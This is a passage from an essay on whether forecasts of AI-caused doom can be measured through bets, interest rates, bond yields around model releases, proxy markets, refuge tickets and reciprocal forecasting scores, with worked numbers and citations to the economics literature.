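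The fixed date was just as important. Colbourn gave doom about a 50% chance over the 3.67 years of his bet with Grilo. If he thought the danger was spread evenly, the chance in any four weeks was about 1.4%. If he had been as impatient as a typical Adventist, his cutoff would have been $7.10 instead of $7, a difference too small for any experiment of this size to detect.

Even someone who expected doom on a particular day would stand out only if they were nearly certain of it. Someone who gave the prophecy a 50% chance would have a cutoff of about $14, and at least one Adventist must have asked for more than that, since their average was $20. The method is therefore poor at measuring the moderate or uncertain fears that most people worried about AI describe.

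Each follower also chose alone, and the researchers didn't record any names. The followers had no audience to impress, unlike Colbourn and Yudkowsky, who bet in public.

The followers also didn't have to pay anything back. The couple in Orlando could have taken part without any money, but they would have had no way to repay a prepaid bet, because they had planned to own nothing by the deadline. They might also have denied that they had lost. Two hours after the predicted time, the moderator of an online forum for believers posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time. On May 23, Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place and that the physical end would still come in October. He also refused to return his followers' donations because, he said,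 the end hadn't arrived yet. A bettor who owed money could have made the same excuse, but the researchers' checks were payable in June whatever anyone thought had happened in May.

The experiment did not stop followers from borrowing against the later payment. A follower with slight doubts could have circled $500 and, if that ball came up, put $400 of spending on a credit card before May 21. If the world ended, the card company would never collect, and if it didn't, the check would cover the bill. Even for someone 99% sure the world would end, that is a much better deal than $5. Either the 22 followers had no doubts at all, or they didn't think of combining the choice with a loan, as professional investors routinely do.

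## Reading the chance of doom from market interest rates

Camping's followers turned down $500 payable in June because they expected the Rapture in May. If most people expected the world to end in 2035, hardly anyone would make loans due in 2036, and borrowers would have to offer enormous interest. The US government borrows for up to thirty years, and nobody would repay those bonds after extinction. If a prepaid bet is a loan, the bond market might be the largest bet on doom. Hanson doubted in 2007 that anyone could tell how much of an interest rate comes from people's beliefs and how much from their impatience, but economists have since tried.

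### The interest-rate rule

Suppose Ben is deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year at a real rate of r. Four other numbers matter to him:

- ρ (rho), his pure impatience: how much more he values satisfaction now than the same satisfaction in a year, even if he is sure to be alive for both
- h, the hazard rate: the chance that doom comes during the year, given that it hasn't come already
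- g, the growth of his consumption over the year if the world survives
- γ (gamma), which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to him as he gets richer. If γ is 1, doubling his consumption halves the value of an extra dollar.

If the world survives, Ben gets back 1 + r dollars, but each is worth less to him because he is richer and because he had to wait. He is indifferent when

(1 − h) × (1 + r) / [(1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ] = 1.

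Solving for the rate gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − h),

and if all the numbers are small, this is close to

r = ρ + h + γg.

The real interest rate is therefore roughly the sum of impatience, the hazard rate and a term for expected growth. Economists usually include any risk of death in ρ and call the result the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who also wrote about measuring belief by bets. In the table, ρ is 1% and γ is 1.

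| What people expect | h | g | Rate from the simple rule | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no danger | 0% | 2% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary growth, some danger | 5% | 2% | 8% | 8.4% |
| Ordinary growth, Colbourn's fears | 17% | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Explosive growth, no danger | 0% | 30% | 31% | 31% |

A hazard rate of 5% a year means a 40% chance of doom within ten years. The third row spreads Colbourn's 50% evenly over the 3.67 years of his bet with Grilo.

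One frightened person can't move the market rate. But if most people with money came to believe there was a 5% chance of doom each year while bonds still paid 3%, they would save less and borrow more. Borrowers would then compete for the remaining savings until the rate rose toward 8%.

Expected abundance would also raise interest rates, because people who think they will soon be rich have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the two extremes "doom" and "bliss" and show that they affect asset prices identically if an extra dollar is worthless after either. A high interest rate therefore doesn't reveal which one investors expect, but a low rate seems to be evidence against both.

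### The argument from low rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If investors expected such AI within thirty years, long-term real interest rates should have been high, whether investors thought it would enrich people or kill them.

Long-term real interest rates were low in 2021 and 2022. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so the buyers agreed to get back much less purchasing power than they lent. The US thirty-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%.

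To find out how high rates should have been, Chow and colleagues used a version of the interest-rate rule that allows for uncertainty. They put in the researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of when computers would become powerful enough for transformative AI. Her forecast, slightly smoothed, gave a 2% chance a year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI would cause extinction in 15% of cases and raise growth to 30% a year in the rest.

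The model gave a thirty-year real rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. The actual rate was 1.6%. Because the model's result was too high even without AI, the difference between the two results is more useful than either result alone.

| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
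| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The bottom two rows are the strongest part of the argument. Real rates had never exceeded 5% in Chow and colleagues' data, so investors were not acting as if transformative AI was likely within five or ten years. The top two rows are much less conclusive, because ordinary economic news can move long-term rates by a percentage point. In 2022 alone, the thirty-year real rate rose by two points, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

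The model also implies that we can learn little about doom in particular from interest rates, because the predicted rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

### Whether rates really follow expectations

The argument depends on people saving less when they expect to be rich or dead soon. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, Chow and colleagues found that when ten-year real rates were higher, growth over the following ten years tended to be faster. By this pattern, the American rate at the end of 2022 pointed to growth of 2.6% a year, far below explosive growth.

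But the data go back to 1985 at the earliest, and the ten-year periods overlap. Rates and growth both declined over these decades, so the many observations may be closer to one long trend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, partly addressed this by using professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth estimates for a country, its real rate tended to rise too. This is better evidence because a slow common trend has little effect on changes from one survey to the next. Still, these revisions were fractions of a percentage point, and nobody has observed how savers behave when they expect growth of 30%.

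Chow and colleagues found almost no research on extinction, so they relied on studies of people who expected to live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and farmers invested more when researchers told them they would probably live longer than they had thought. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These effects are in the predicted direction, but they concern decisions by individuals, who can't change the interest rate. The dying patients discussed earlier also changed their financial behavior surprisingly little.

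### Extinction, one's own death and the will to prevent it

Extinction, unlike an ordinary death, leaves no heirs to save for. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, build this difference into a model. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. Someone who cares only about themselves gives satisfaction a year from now a weight of

(1 − h) × (1 − m).

Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, in a population where births exactly replace deaths, gives next year a weight of 1 − h, where h is the yearly chance of extinction. If h is 2% and m, the yearly chance of dying from other causes, is 1%, the selfish person discounts next year by about 3% and the family-minded person by 2%. Having children makes up for a person's own death but not for extinction, so the studies from Malawi may understate how much a fear of extinction would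 reduce saving.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that as people recognize a greater danger of extinction, they become more impatient and less willing to pay for distant benefits, including a safer world. If the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, a benefit fifty years away keeps 95% of its weight, compared with only 36% if the risk is 2%.

They allow one exception: people may still pay for a measure they believe would reduce the danger itself. That covers most of what people would call prevention. Colbourn, for instance, puts the chance of doom very high and donates to PauseAI because he thinks a pause would work.

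The paradox still partly holds when a measure removes only part of the danger. Cutting the hazard rate from 1% to zero raises the weight of a benefit fifty years away from 61% to 100%, a gain of 39 points. Cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the weight from 36% to 61%, a gain of 25 points, because the remaining danger may destroy whatever the measure saved. But someone who might be killed next year can want to prevent that without caring about benefits fifty years away.

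### A trillion dollars and two trades

If low rates were a mistake, someone could profit from them. A bond's price falls when interest rates rise, by an amount that depends on its duration. A bond with a duration of four years loses about 4% of its value for each percentage point rise. In early 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury debt with an average duration of about four years. If rates rose by three points, as Cotra's forecast implied, these investors would lose about 12%, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would come from bonds with over ten years to run, so Chow and colleagues rounded down to $1 trillion.

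Bondholders would lose that amount, but a few farsighted traders could not win all of it. Traders gain only on the bonds they have bet against, and bets on that scale would push rates up long before the traders had finished placing them.

Chow and colleagues suggested two trades to people who think the market is wrong. One is to bet that rates will rise by borrowing bonds, selling them, and buying them back after the price has fallen. They estimated that a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose 60% if rates rose by three percentage points. The duration rule exaggerates the loss for such a large change, and about 44% is more realistic for a payment due in twenty years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about betting against thirty-year government bonds in this way.

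The other trade is to borrow now, and perhaps donate the money to AI safety work. As with a prepaid bet, extinction would cancel the debt, so a patient person who sees a 50% chance of extinction in the next year should accept a one-year loan at any real rate below 100%.

Borrowing pays off even if the market never corrects its mistake, but betting on higher rates pays off only if rates rise while there is still time to spend the profit. A trader can make that bet by selling a borrowed bond. As with a loan, the trader gets cash now and has an obligation later, in this case to return the bond, which doom would cancel. But the broker holds the cash as security and usually asks for more on top, so the trader can't spend it in the meantime and is in the same position as Alice with her locked account.

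### Whether a believer would ever be paid

To illustrate the problem, a critic of the argument imagined a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If money is worthless by then, the machine is like a Yes share on extinction, which is worth buying only in the hope of reselling it.

A bet on higher interest rates can pay before doom arrives, but only if other investors come to expect it early enough. Suppose Alice correctly expects AI to cause doom in 2036. If other investors come to agree with her in 2033, rates rise and she has three years to spend her winnings, but if they agree only a week before the end, she has a week. In the meantime, rates may fall for unrelated reasons, and her broker may force her to close the position at a loss. So Alice needs to predict when other investors will become frightened, which takes a different skill from predicting AI.

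The critic also doubted that a few well-informed people could move interest rates. When a company's shares are too cheap, a small number of rich investors can buy them until the price is right. Investors who expect doom have less reason to correct a bond market that ignores it, because they don't expect to enjoy the profits. They could spend more and save less, but this would barely change global savings, which are a quarter to a third of the world's income. If those savings were $30 trillion a year, a billionaire who spent an extra $100 million a year would reduce them by about 0.0003%. The critic thought that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before rates moved, so rates reflect the views of prosperous households more than those of experts.

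Chow and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They accepted that a trader might never be paid if AI killed everyone overnight, but argued that refusing the bet for this reason requires two strong beliefs: that AI will go from manageable to lethal almost at once, and that professional investors won't see it coming. They added that borrowing doesn't depend on either belief. Another defender of the argument thought it strange to be confident that AI could have put accountants out of work and artists on the streets without bond traders noticing something important.

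The reply is convincing if AI develops gradually, since traders would have years of visible change to react to. It is much weaker against people like Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an AI could improve itself very rapidly. The advice to borrow also shows only what a believer should do with their own money, not how a few believers, most of whom can't borrow much, would raise the market rate enough to reflect their fears. Low rates are therefore good evidence of what most savers expect, but weaker evidence of what the best-informed investors expect.

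Another participant in the debate thought the best-informed investors had revealed their views more directly. Those who expected powerful AI were buying shares in chipmakers and AI companies. They could do that while believing AI might kill them, because they also thought property might keep its value. In this participant's experience, most investors didn't expect explosive growth.

### When progress in AI would lower rates

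The simple rule treats growth as certain. When it isn't, people save more in case things go badly for them, and this lowers rates. If growth varies in the way economists usually assume, the rule becomes

r = ρ + h + γg − ½ × γ² × (variance of growth).

Suppose γ is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, or a variance of 0.01. The last term then lowers the real rate by two percentage points, enough to cancel the rise caused by a 2% yearly chance of doom. A worker who thinks AI might kill everyone, but is more likely to take her job, could easily save more than before.

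Inequality has a similar effect. Chow and colleagues thought the rich would determine interest rates even if only they benefited from AI, and that growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone. But in a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, presented in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the rate on safe bonds still falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer. This fits Trammell and Patel's warning about people who live on wages. Rates might therefore be low even when people expect a boom.

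Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues consider a case in which growth consists largely of new products. If AI produced treatments and pleasures that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar might be as valuable to a rich person in 2040 as it is now, and people who expected such growth would have no reason to save less.

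In that case, only the fear of extinction would push rates up. High rates would then be better evidence of doom than they are under the simple rule, because abundance could no longer explain them. Low rates would still be evidence against doom but would give no information about growth.

### Bond yields when new AI models appear

The level of interest rates depends on so many things that some economists look instead at how rates change after news about AI. If investors took transformative AI seriously, the release of an impressive new model should affect the price of a thirty-year government bond, even though the bond has nothing to do with AI. By the simple rule, the bond's yield, which is the yearly return from buying it and holding it until it matures, should rise.

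Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. Long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around the major model releases of 2023 and 2024. They had expected unusually large movements in both directions, but the movements were of ordinary size, and more of them than usual were downward.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) extended the study in a July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* to cover 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. To test whether chance could explain the result, they also measured yields around 5,000 random sets of dates. Over the 15 trading days before and after a release, the fall in yields was larger than chance would easily produce, even after they allowed for having tested many bonds, but over 30 days on either side it was not.

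They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that seemed to bring AI nearer.

In the simple rule, a falling yield means investors expect slower growth or see less danger. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points if that were the only cause, or 2.9 points over 30 releases. But the thirty-year real yield was only about 1.6% at the end of 2022, shortly after the first release. For the yearly chance of doom to fall by 2.9 points, it would have had to start at 2.9% or more, which would have kept yields well above 1.6% unless something else was holding them down. Growing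 confidence that humanity will survive is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline.

Another test supports this by comparing the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one, each making a single payment on the same day. Both would be worthless after doom, so if the only change is that investors think doom less likely, both prices should rise by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio did change for bonds of about nine years and longer. The change was only marginally significant at first and clearer for the longest bonds, so this is helpful but not overwhelming evidence that something other than doom was involved.

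They discuss several other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI makes rich shareholders richer, and they put much of their new wealth into safe bonds. A third is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. In that case, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but its price hardly moved. In a further puzzle, the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fall around releases of proprietary models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

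The study is fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but poor evidence of how likely they think doom is. The falling yields could mean that investors came to think doom less likely, but several other explanations fit about as well.

### Real yields in late 2026

Real interest rates are much higher now than when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first wrote. The ten-year real yield had reached 2.95% by early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In August, the Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that term since October 2001 (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

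The thirty-year real yield has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. Someone who followed the advice to bet on higher rates would probably have made money, since a rise of that size cuts the value of an inflation-linked payment due in twenty years by about a quarter.

The rise is also close to the 1.1 points that the 2023 model assigned to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But in a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin said the increase since the pandemic probably came from central banks' efforts to control inflation. He put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He maintained that investors weren't expecting 30% growth in the next five or ten years, but conceded that 5% growth would be hard to detect in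 interest rates.

He and his two colleagues revised their paper in June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the three still find that countries with higher expected growth have higher real rates, and they acknowledge that uncertainty about AI could lead people to save more, which would lower rates.

A small hazard rate is as hard to detect as growth of 5%. The table starts from a real yield of 3% and uses the simple rule to calculate the implied hazard rate of doom under different assumptions about impatience and growth.

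| Impatience (ρ) | Growth term (γg) | Hazard rate left over | Chance of doom in thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 26% |
| 0% | 1% | 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 3% | Below zero | No sensible answer |

All of these assumptions are defensible. Growiec and Prettner note that people's yearly discount rate averages about 33% in laboratory experiments, while economists who model whole countries typically use about 5%. These figures differ too much for anyone to subtract the discount rate from a 3% yield and trust the result.

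The yield also depends on factors that the simple rule leaves out. When a government borrows more, it often has to pay a higher rate to get investors to hold the extra bonds. Investors also want compensation for the risk that a long-term bond will lose value before they sell it. In August, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds and rely more on short-term debt. Enna reports that thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points. Anyone who attributed that fall to the hazard rate would conclude that the chance of doom in the next thirty years had dropped by nearly three percentage points.

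Investment in AI also raises rates. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. Halperin cites a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued to build data centers. When companies borrow this much, savers can ask for more interest even if none of them expects doom or fast growth. The spending does suggest that the companies expect fast growth, since Wachter and Wachter calculate that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't keep up. But this is evidence of optimism about AI, which raises rates just as fear of doom does.

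AI could also have the opposite effect on government borrowing. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, written for bond investors, suggests that AI may lower real rates for some years because nervous households save more and investors expect healthier public finances.

Inflation is a further complication, especially with ordinary bonds. The thirty-year Treasury yield was 5.295% on November 23, down from a peak of 5.664% in October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). A large part of that yield compensates lenders for rising prices. On August 20, for example, Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, split a yield of 5.26% into a real yield of 3.02% and 2.24% for inflation.

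Inflation-linked bonds remove most of this problem. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was mostly in real yields, so expected inflation explains little of it. But inflation can raise real yields indirectly if investors think central banks will keep interest rates high to fight it. Inflation-linked bonds are also harder to sell quickly than ordinary ones, so buyers ask for a slightly higher yield.

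These complications typically add or subtract a percentage point or two, which could easily hide a hazard rate of 1% a year, or a one in four chance of doom within thirty years. Colbourn's estimate implies a hazard rate of 17%, which would be visible in current yields if most investors shared his view and could act on it. Real yields are near 3%, which shows that most investors don't share his view, but not whether he is wrong.

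## Designs that avoid waiting for the end

With bonds and prepaid bets, one side waits years for a payment it would never get if the world ended, so impatience, credit and trust all affect the price. Some proposed bets settle sooner or use something other than money, and some forecasting contests pay people without anyone learning the outcome.

### Betting on laws that might prevent doom

The LessWrong user who objected that the doom side must keep double the advance unspent also suggested an alternative. The doom side could bet that protective laws will pass, such as a federal moratorium on data centers before 2030 or a serious agreement between the US and China on advanced AI. This is a proxy bet, meaning a bet on an observable event correlated with doom or survival. Someone who thinks such a law would make survival more likely also expects money to be more useful if it passes.

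Suppose a contract pays $1 if a moratorium passes before 2030 and costs 10 cents. Alice buys 100 contracts for $10, so she gains $90 if it passes and loses $10 if it doesn't. She thinks it has an 8% chance, which means she expects to lose $2 on average. But she also thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with the moratorium and only a 40% chance without it. If she can use the money only if humanity survives, a dollar is worth twice as much to her when the law passes. Counting a dollar without the law as 1, her expected gain is

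0.08 × 2 × 90 − 0.92 × 1 × 10 = 5.2.

She should therefore take the bet at any price up to about 15 cents. Ben also gives the law an 8% chance but sees no danger from AI, so he gains by selling at any price above 8 cents. The two can trade even though they agree on the law's chances. Anyone who likes betting on politics could take Ben's side, not just AI enthusiasts.

Alice's price still doesn't show how likely she thinks doom is. A dollar would also be worth twice as much to her with the law as without it if she put the chance of survival at 100% and 50%, or at 20% and 10%. If she thought doom was 90% likely whether or not the law passed, she would have no special reason to bet on the law passing.

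One reader doubted that Alice could know which side to take. If no law comes close to passing, money can't do much to prevent doom, and if an excellent law passes, nobody needs the money. Money might do the most good after a middling law passes or a better one narrowly fails. The proposer meant money that people spend on themselves, but a similar problem arises there. Good laws might lead to a superintelligence that serves everyone, leaving only a few prestige goods scarce. If a dollar were worth half as much to Alice after the moratorium passed, her break-even price would fall to about 4 cents, and she should sell contracts at 10 cents instead of buying them.

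Another objection is that Alice's bet gives Ben a reason to block the law. He will be $100 better off if it fails than if it passes, and he may not have cared about it before the bet. Alice has the same amount riding on the law passing, but she wanted it to pass anyway. She also can't give her $10 to the campaign for the law until the bet is settled.

The incentive to influence the outcome hardly matters for a $10 bet, but it might in a large market. In the comments on *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a reader worried that such markets would tempt people to cause disasters, just as gamblers bribe athletes. Another replied that anyone can already buy oil futures and blow up a pipeline, yet terrorists don't seem to raise money this way. That is some reassurance about sabotage, but bettors could also lobby against a law, which is legal and much easier.

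Bets like Alice's can also mislead people who use the market to forecast the law. If enough buyers share her reasons, the price could approach 15 cents even when everyone thinks the law has an 8% chance of passing. One participant wondered whether the gap could be useful, because if protective laws passed less often than their prices implied, that would be a sign that traders feared doom. But telling 8% from 15% reliably would take roughly a hundred independent votes, and legislatures don't vote on that many moratoriums.

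### Whether proxies say anything about doom

Proxy bets can also be about events other than the passage of laws. One commenter offered to bet that an AI would be operating independently of humans by 2030, that AIs would govern cults by 2035, and that deaths caused by AI would exceed 0.001 per 100,000 people by 2050. That rate is about 80 deaths at today's world population. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox listed milestones such as a head of state discussing an "intelligence explosion". He noted that many such bets make sense only if AI develops slowly enough for the winners to enjoy their money.

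The best evidence on how such events relate to views about doom comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who had unusually accurate records on short-term questions. The tournament asked 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to be resolved.

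Some of these would have made good proxy bets. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so an expert could have bought a contract from a superforecaster for 5 cents that paid out $1.

But winning that bet would not have shown that the expert's estimate of extinction risk was more reliable. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. People's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

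A proxy to bet on may also be hard to find. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted a finding that the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect roughly the same things to happen over the next few years, a bet on those years can't settle their disagreement about what follows.

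### Paying in work, conversation and credit

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wanted help more than money, had already suggested trading years of work. In November 2020, posting as kokotajlod (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, he made three offers to people who expected powerful AI to take longer than he did:

- He would pay them now if they promised to say publicly that he had been right, and to give him a platform, should they later come round to his view.
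- He would pay them for a recorded two-hour conversation about when AI would arrive, plus a coupon for another.
- They would spend a share of their working hours on projects of his choice for five years, and afterward he would spend the same share of his on theirs for the rest of his life.

If the share in the third offer was 10% of a 2,000-hour year, the other person would give Kokotajlo 1,000 hours. If Kokotajlo then worked for another thirty years, he would give back 6,000 hours.

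Rohin Shah, who also worked on AI safety, turned this offer down. He thought he would probably have 10 to 100 times less impact on research that didn't excite him, so his 1,000 hours might do as much good as 10 to 100 hours of his usual work. He expected Kokotajlo to be similarly ineffective on projects that Shah chose. Kokotajlo agreed with the criticism. Hours of research vary in value from person to person much more than dollars do.

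Kokotajlo saw that his first offer was flawed because the person who took his money would also decide whether he had been right, and would have a reason to decide that he hadn't. Shah said he would give credit without being paid. The offer is therefore useful only with people who would admit a mistake because of a bet but not otherwise, a group Kokotajlo conceded was perhaps narrow.

The conversations came closest to a deal. Shah valued his time at $1,000 an hour, so two conversations would cost at most $4,000, and Kokotajlo said he might pay it. Shah doubted that either of them would change his mind, since in his experience people rarely act differently after such talks. He later said he would probably talk for free if Kokotajlo had no other way to understand his position. Another reader, Neel Nanda, offered to talk for free.

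Kokotajlo's offer of $4,000 is some evidence of his beliefs. If he thought he had a 10% chance of persuading Shah and cared about nothing else, success must have been worth at least $40,000 to him. But the offer was a purchase rather than a bet, because the payment would have been the same whether AI arrived in 2025 or 2095.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy, *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, a reader proposed betting a percentage of everything the bettors would have after AI transformed the world, including influence. Kokotajlo wasn't interested, because he cared about making the change go well and relatively little about his influence afterward. He offered to take some of the reader's influence now and return some of his own later. This bet would give one side influence in advance, with no obvious way to make him return it.

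### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson wanted something people could trade now that would stay valuable as close to the end as possible, so in *Refuge Markets* he proposed tickets to a shelter. His example is a mine with years of food and power, housing forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. It would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would entitle its holder to one of the amateur places for a set period.

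A refuge ticket, unlike a Yes share on extinction, is useful to its holder when disaster strikes, so its price should rise with the danger.

The price would also depend on how rich people were and how much they liked staying in mines. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore paired each refuge with a "resort", a nearby place to stay that was similarly basic but offered little protection. For example, the resort could be a cheap airport hotel, with the refuge dug beneath it. He proposed measuring danger by the number of resort tickets that people would exchange for one refuge ticket.

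Suppose a week at the resort costs $200, and a typical buyer would pay $2 million for a place in the refuge if disaster struck that week. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the protection is worth $200, so a refuge ticket trades for two resort tickets. In general,

refuge price / resort price = 1 + (chance of disaster × value of a place) / resort price.

An onlooker who doesn't know the $2 million can't work out the chance of disaster from this ratio, but can still make comparisons. Hanson suggested tickets that would be valid only if the government began a certain program, such as an attempt to cool the climate. If a refuge ticket traded for three resort tickets with the program and two without it, the part of the ratio above 1 would be twice as large with the program, meaning that traders expected twice as much danger. The program might not be the cause, since a government might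 start it only after the climate had become more dangerous.

The tickets don't work for extinction, because a place in the refuge is worth nothing if the disaster would kill the people there too. The ratio then stays at 1, however likely the disaster is. Traders who feared an AI that would leave no survivors wouldn't pay extra for the refuge. Hanson suggested several grades of refuge to show how severe a disaster people expected, but no grade could cover a disaster that nobody survived.

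Tickets also have limits in disasters that leave survivors. Fox pointed out that the holder must have time to reach the shelter, and that whoever runs it must still honor the ticket. A reader of *Refuge Markets* expected powerful people to confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied to this kind of worry that prices are useful as long as tickets have a substantial chance of being honored, and that comparisons between policies go wrong only if a policy changes that chance. Because some holders might not claim their place, he proposed selling second- and third-priority tickets to it. He didn't know how best to correct for changes in the number of shelters.

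Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the costs, so someone would have to subsidize the system to get the information and improve the odds of human survival. *You can't really bet on doom* describes how some people already buy bunkers, tinned food and land in New Zealand for similar reasons. The prices of these goods are harder to interpret, because people also buy New Zealand land to live on and farm.

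### Asking the survivors how lucky they were

Manifold, a site where people trade play money, has a market called *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*. In 2100, a panel of experts will estimate how likely humanity's survival had been as of January 1, 2024, and traders are forecasting that estimate.

The experts will give their answer as a beta distribution, which describes an uncertain probability with two numbers, alpha and beta. Alpha works like a count of successes and beta like a count of failures, and the average probability is alpha / (alpha + beta). If both are 1, the average is 50%. One success raises alpha to 2 and the average to 67%.

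The experts will know that humanity survived, which traders in 2024 did not know, so the market's creator subtracts one from the experts' alpha. This takes their 67% back to 50%. Alpha and beta each have their own market, and the page for beta shows an expected value of 2.2 but very little trading.

The correction works if the experts have learned nothing except that humanity survived. By 2100 they will know much more, and this brings the bias back. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and humanity has a 99% chance of surviving if it is easy and a 1% chance if it is hard. The chance of survival today is then 50%. But in 99% of the futures with survivors, AI was easy to control, and if the experts have discovered this, they will say that survival was 99% likely. Traders are paid only if humanity survives, so they should forecast an average answer of about 98%. Subtracting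 one from alpha makes almost no difference if the experts are confident, because their alpha will be large.

Having judges answer sooner would reduce this problem. Fox suggested betting on how people will bet closer to the event, and mentioned a proposal to ask twenty named people in 2040 which of two routes to human-level AI looked more likely. These people would know less than experts in 2100, but they would answer before anyone knew how the century had ended.

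### Predicting other forecasters

Forecasters can also be scored against one another now, without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other team to try to forecast accurately, the best strategy is to do the same.

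Everyone could also agree on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they all win if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Nobody gains by giving a different answer from the others. But if one of them is known to always do the work, the other two have to do it as well.

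Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In the table, a lower score means a smaller error.

| How the group could win | People | Median error score |
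|---|---|---|
| Being closest to the actual results | 423 | −0.53 |
| Being closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 |

The reciprocal group, who were scored on how well they predicted the panel, did about as well as the group scored on results, and both did better than the group with no incentive. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on results.

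This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it would work for extinction. The panel of 17 superforecasters was competing for prizes based on the actual results, so people who tried to match the panel had a target set by forecasters with an incentive to be accurate. For extinction, every team would be trying to match another team, and none could win prizes based on the actual results.

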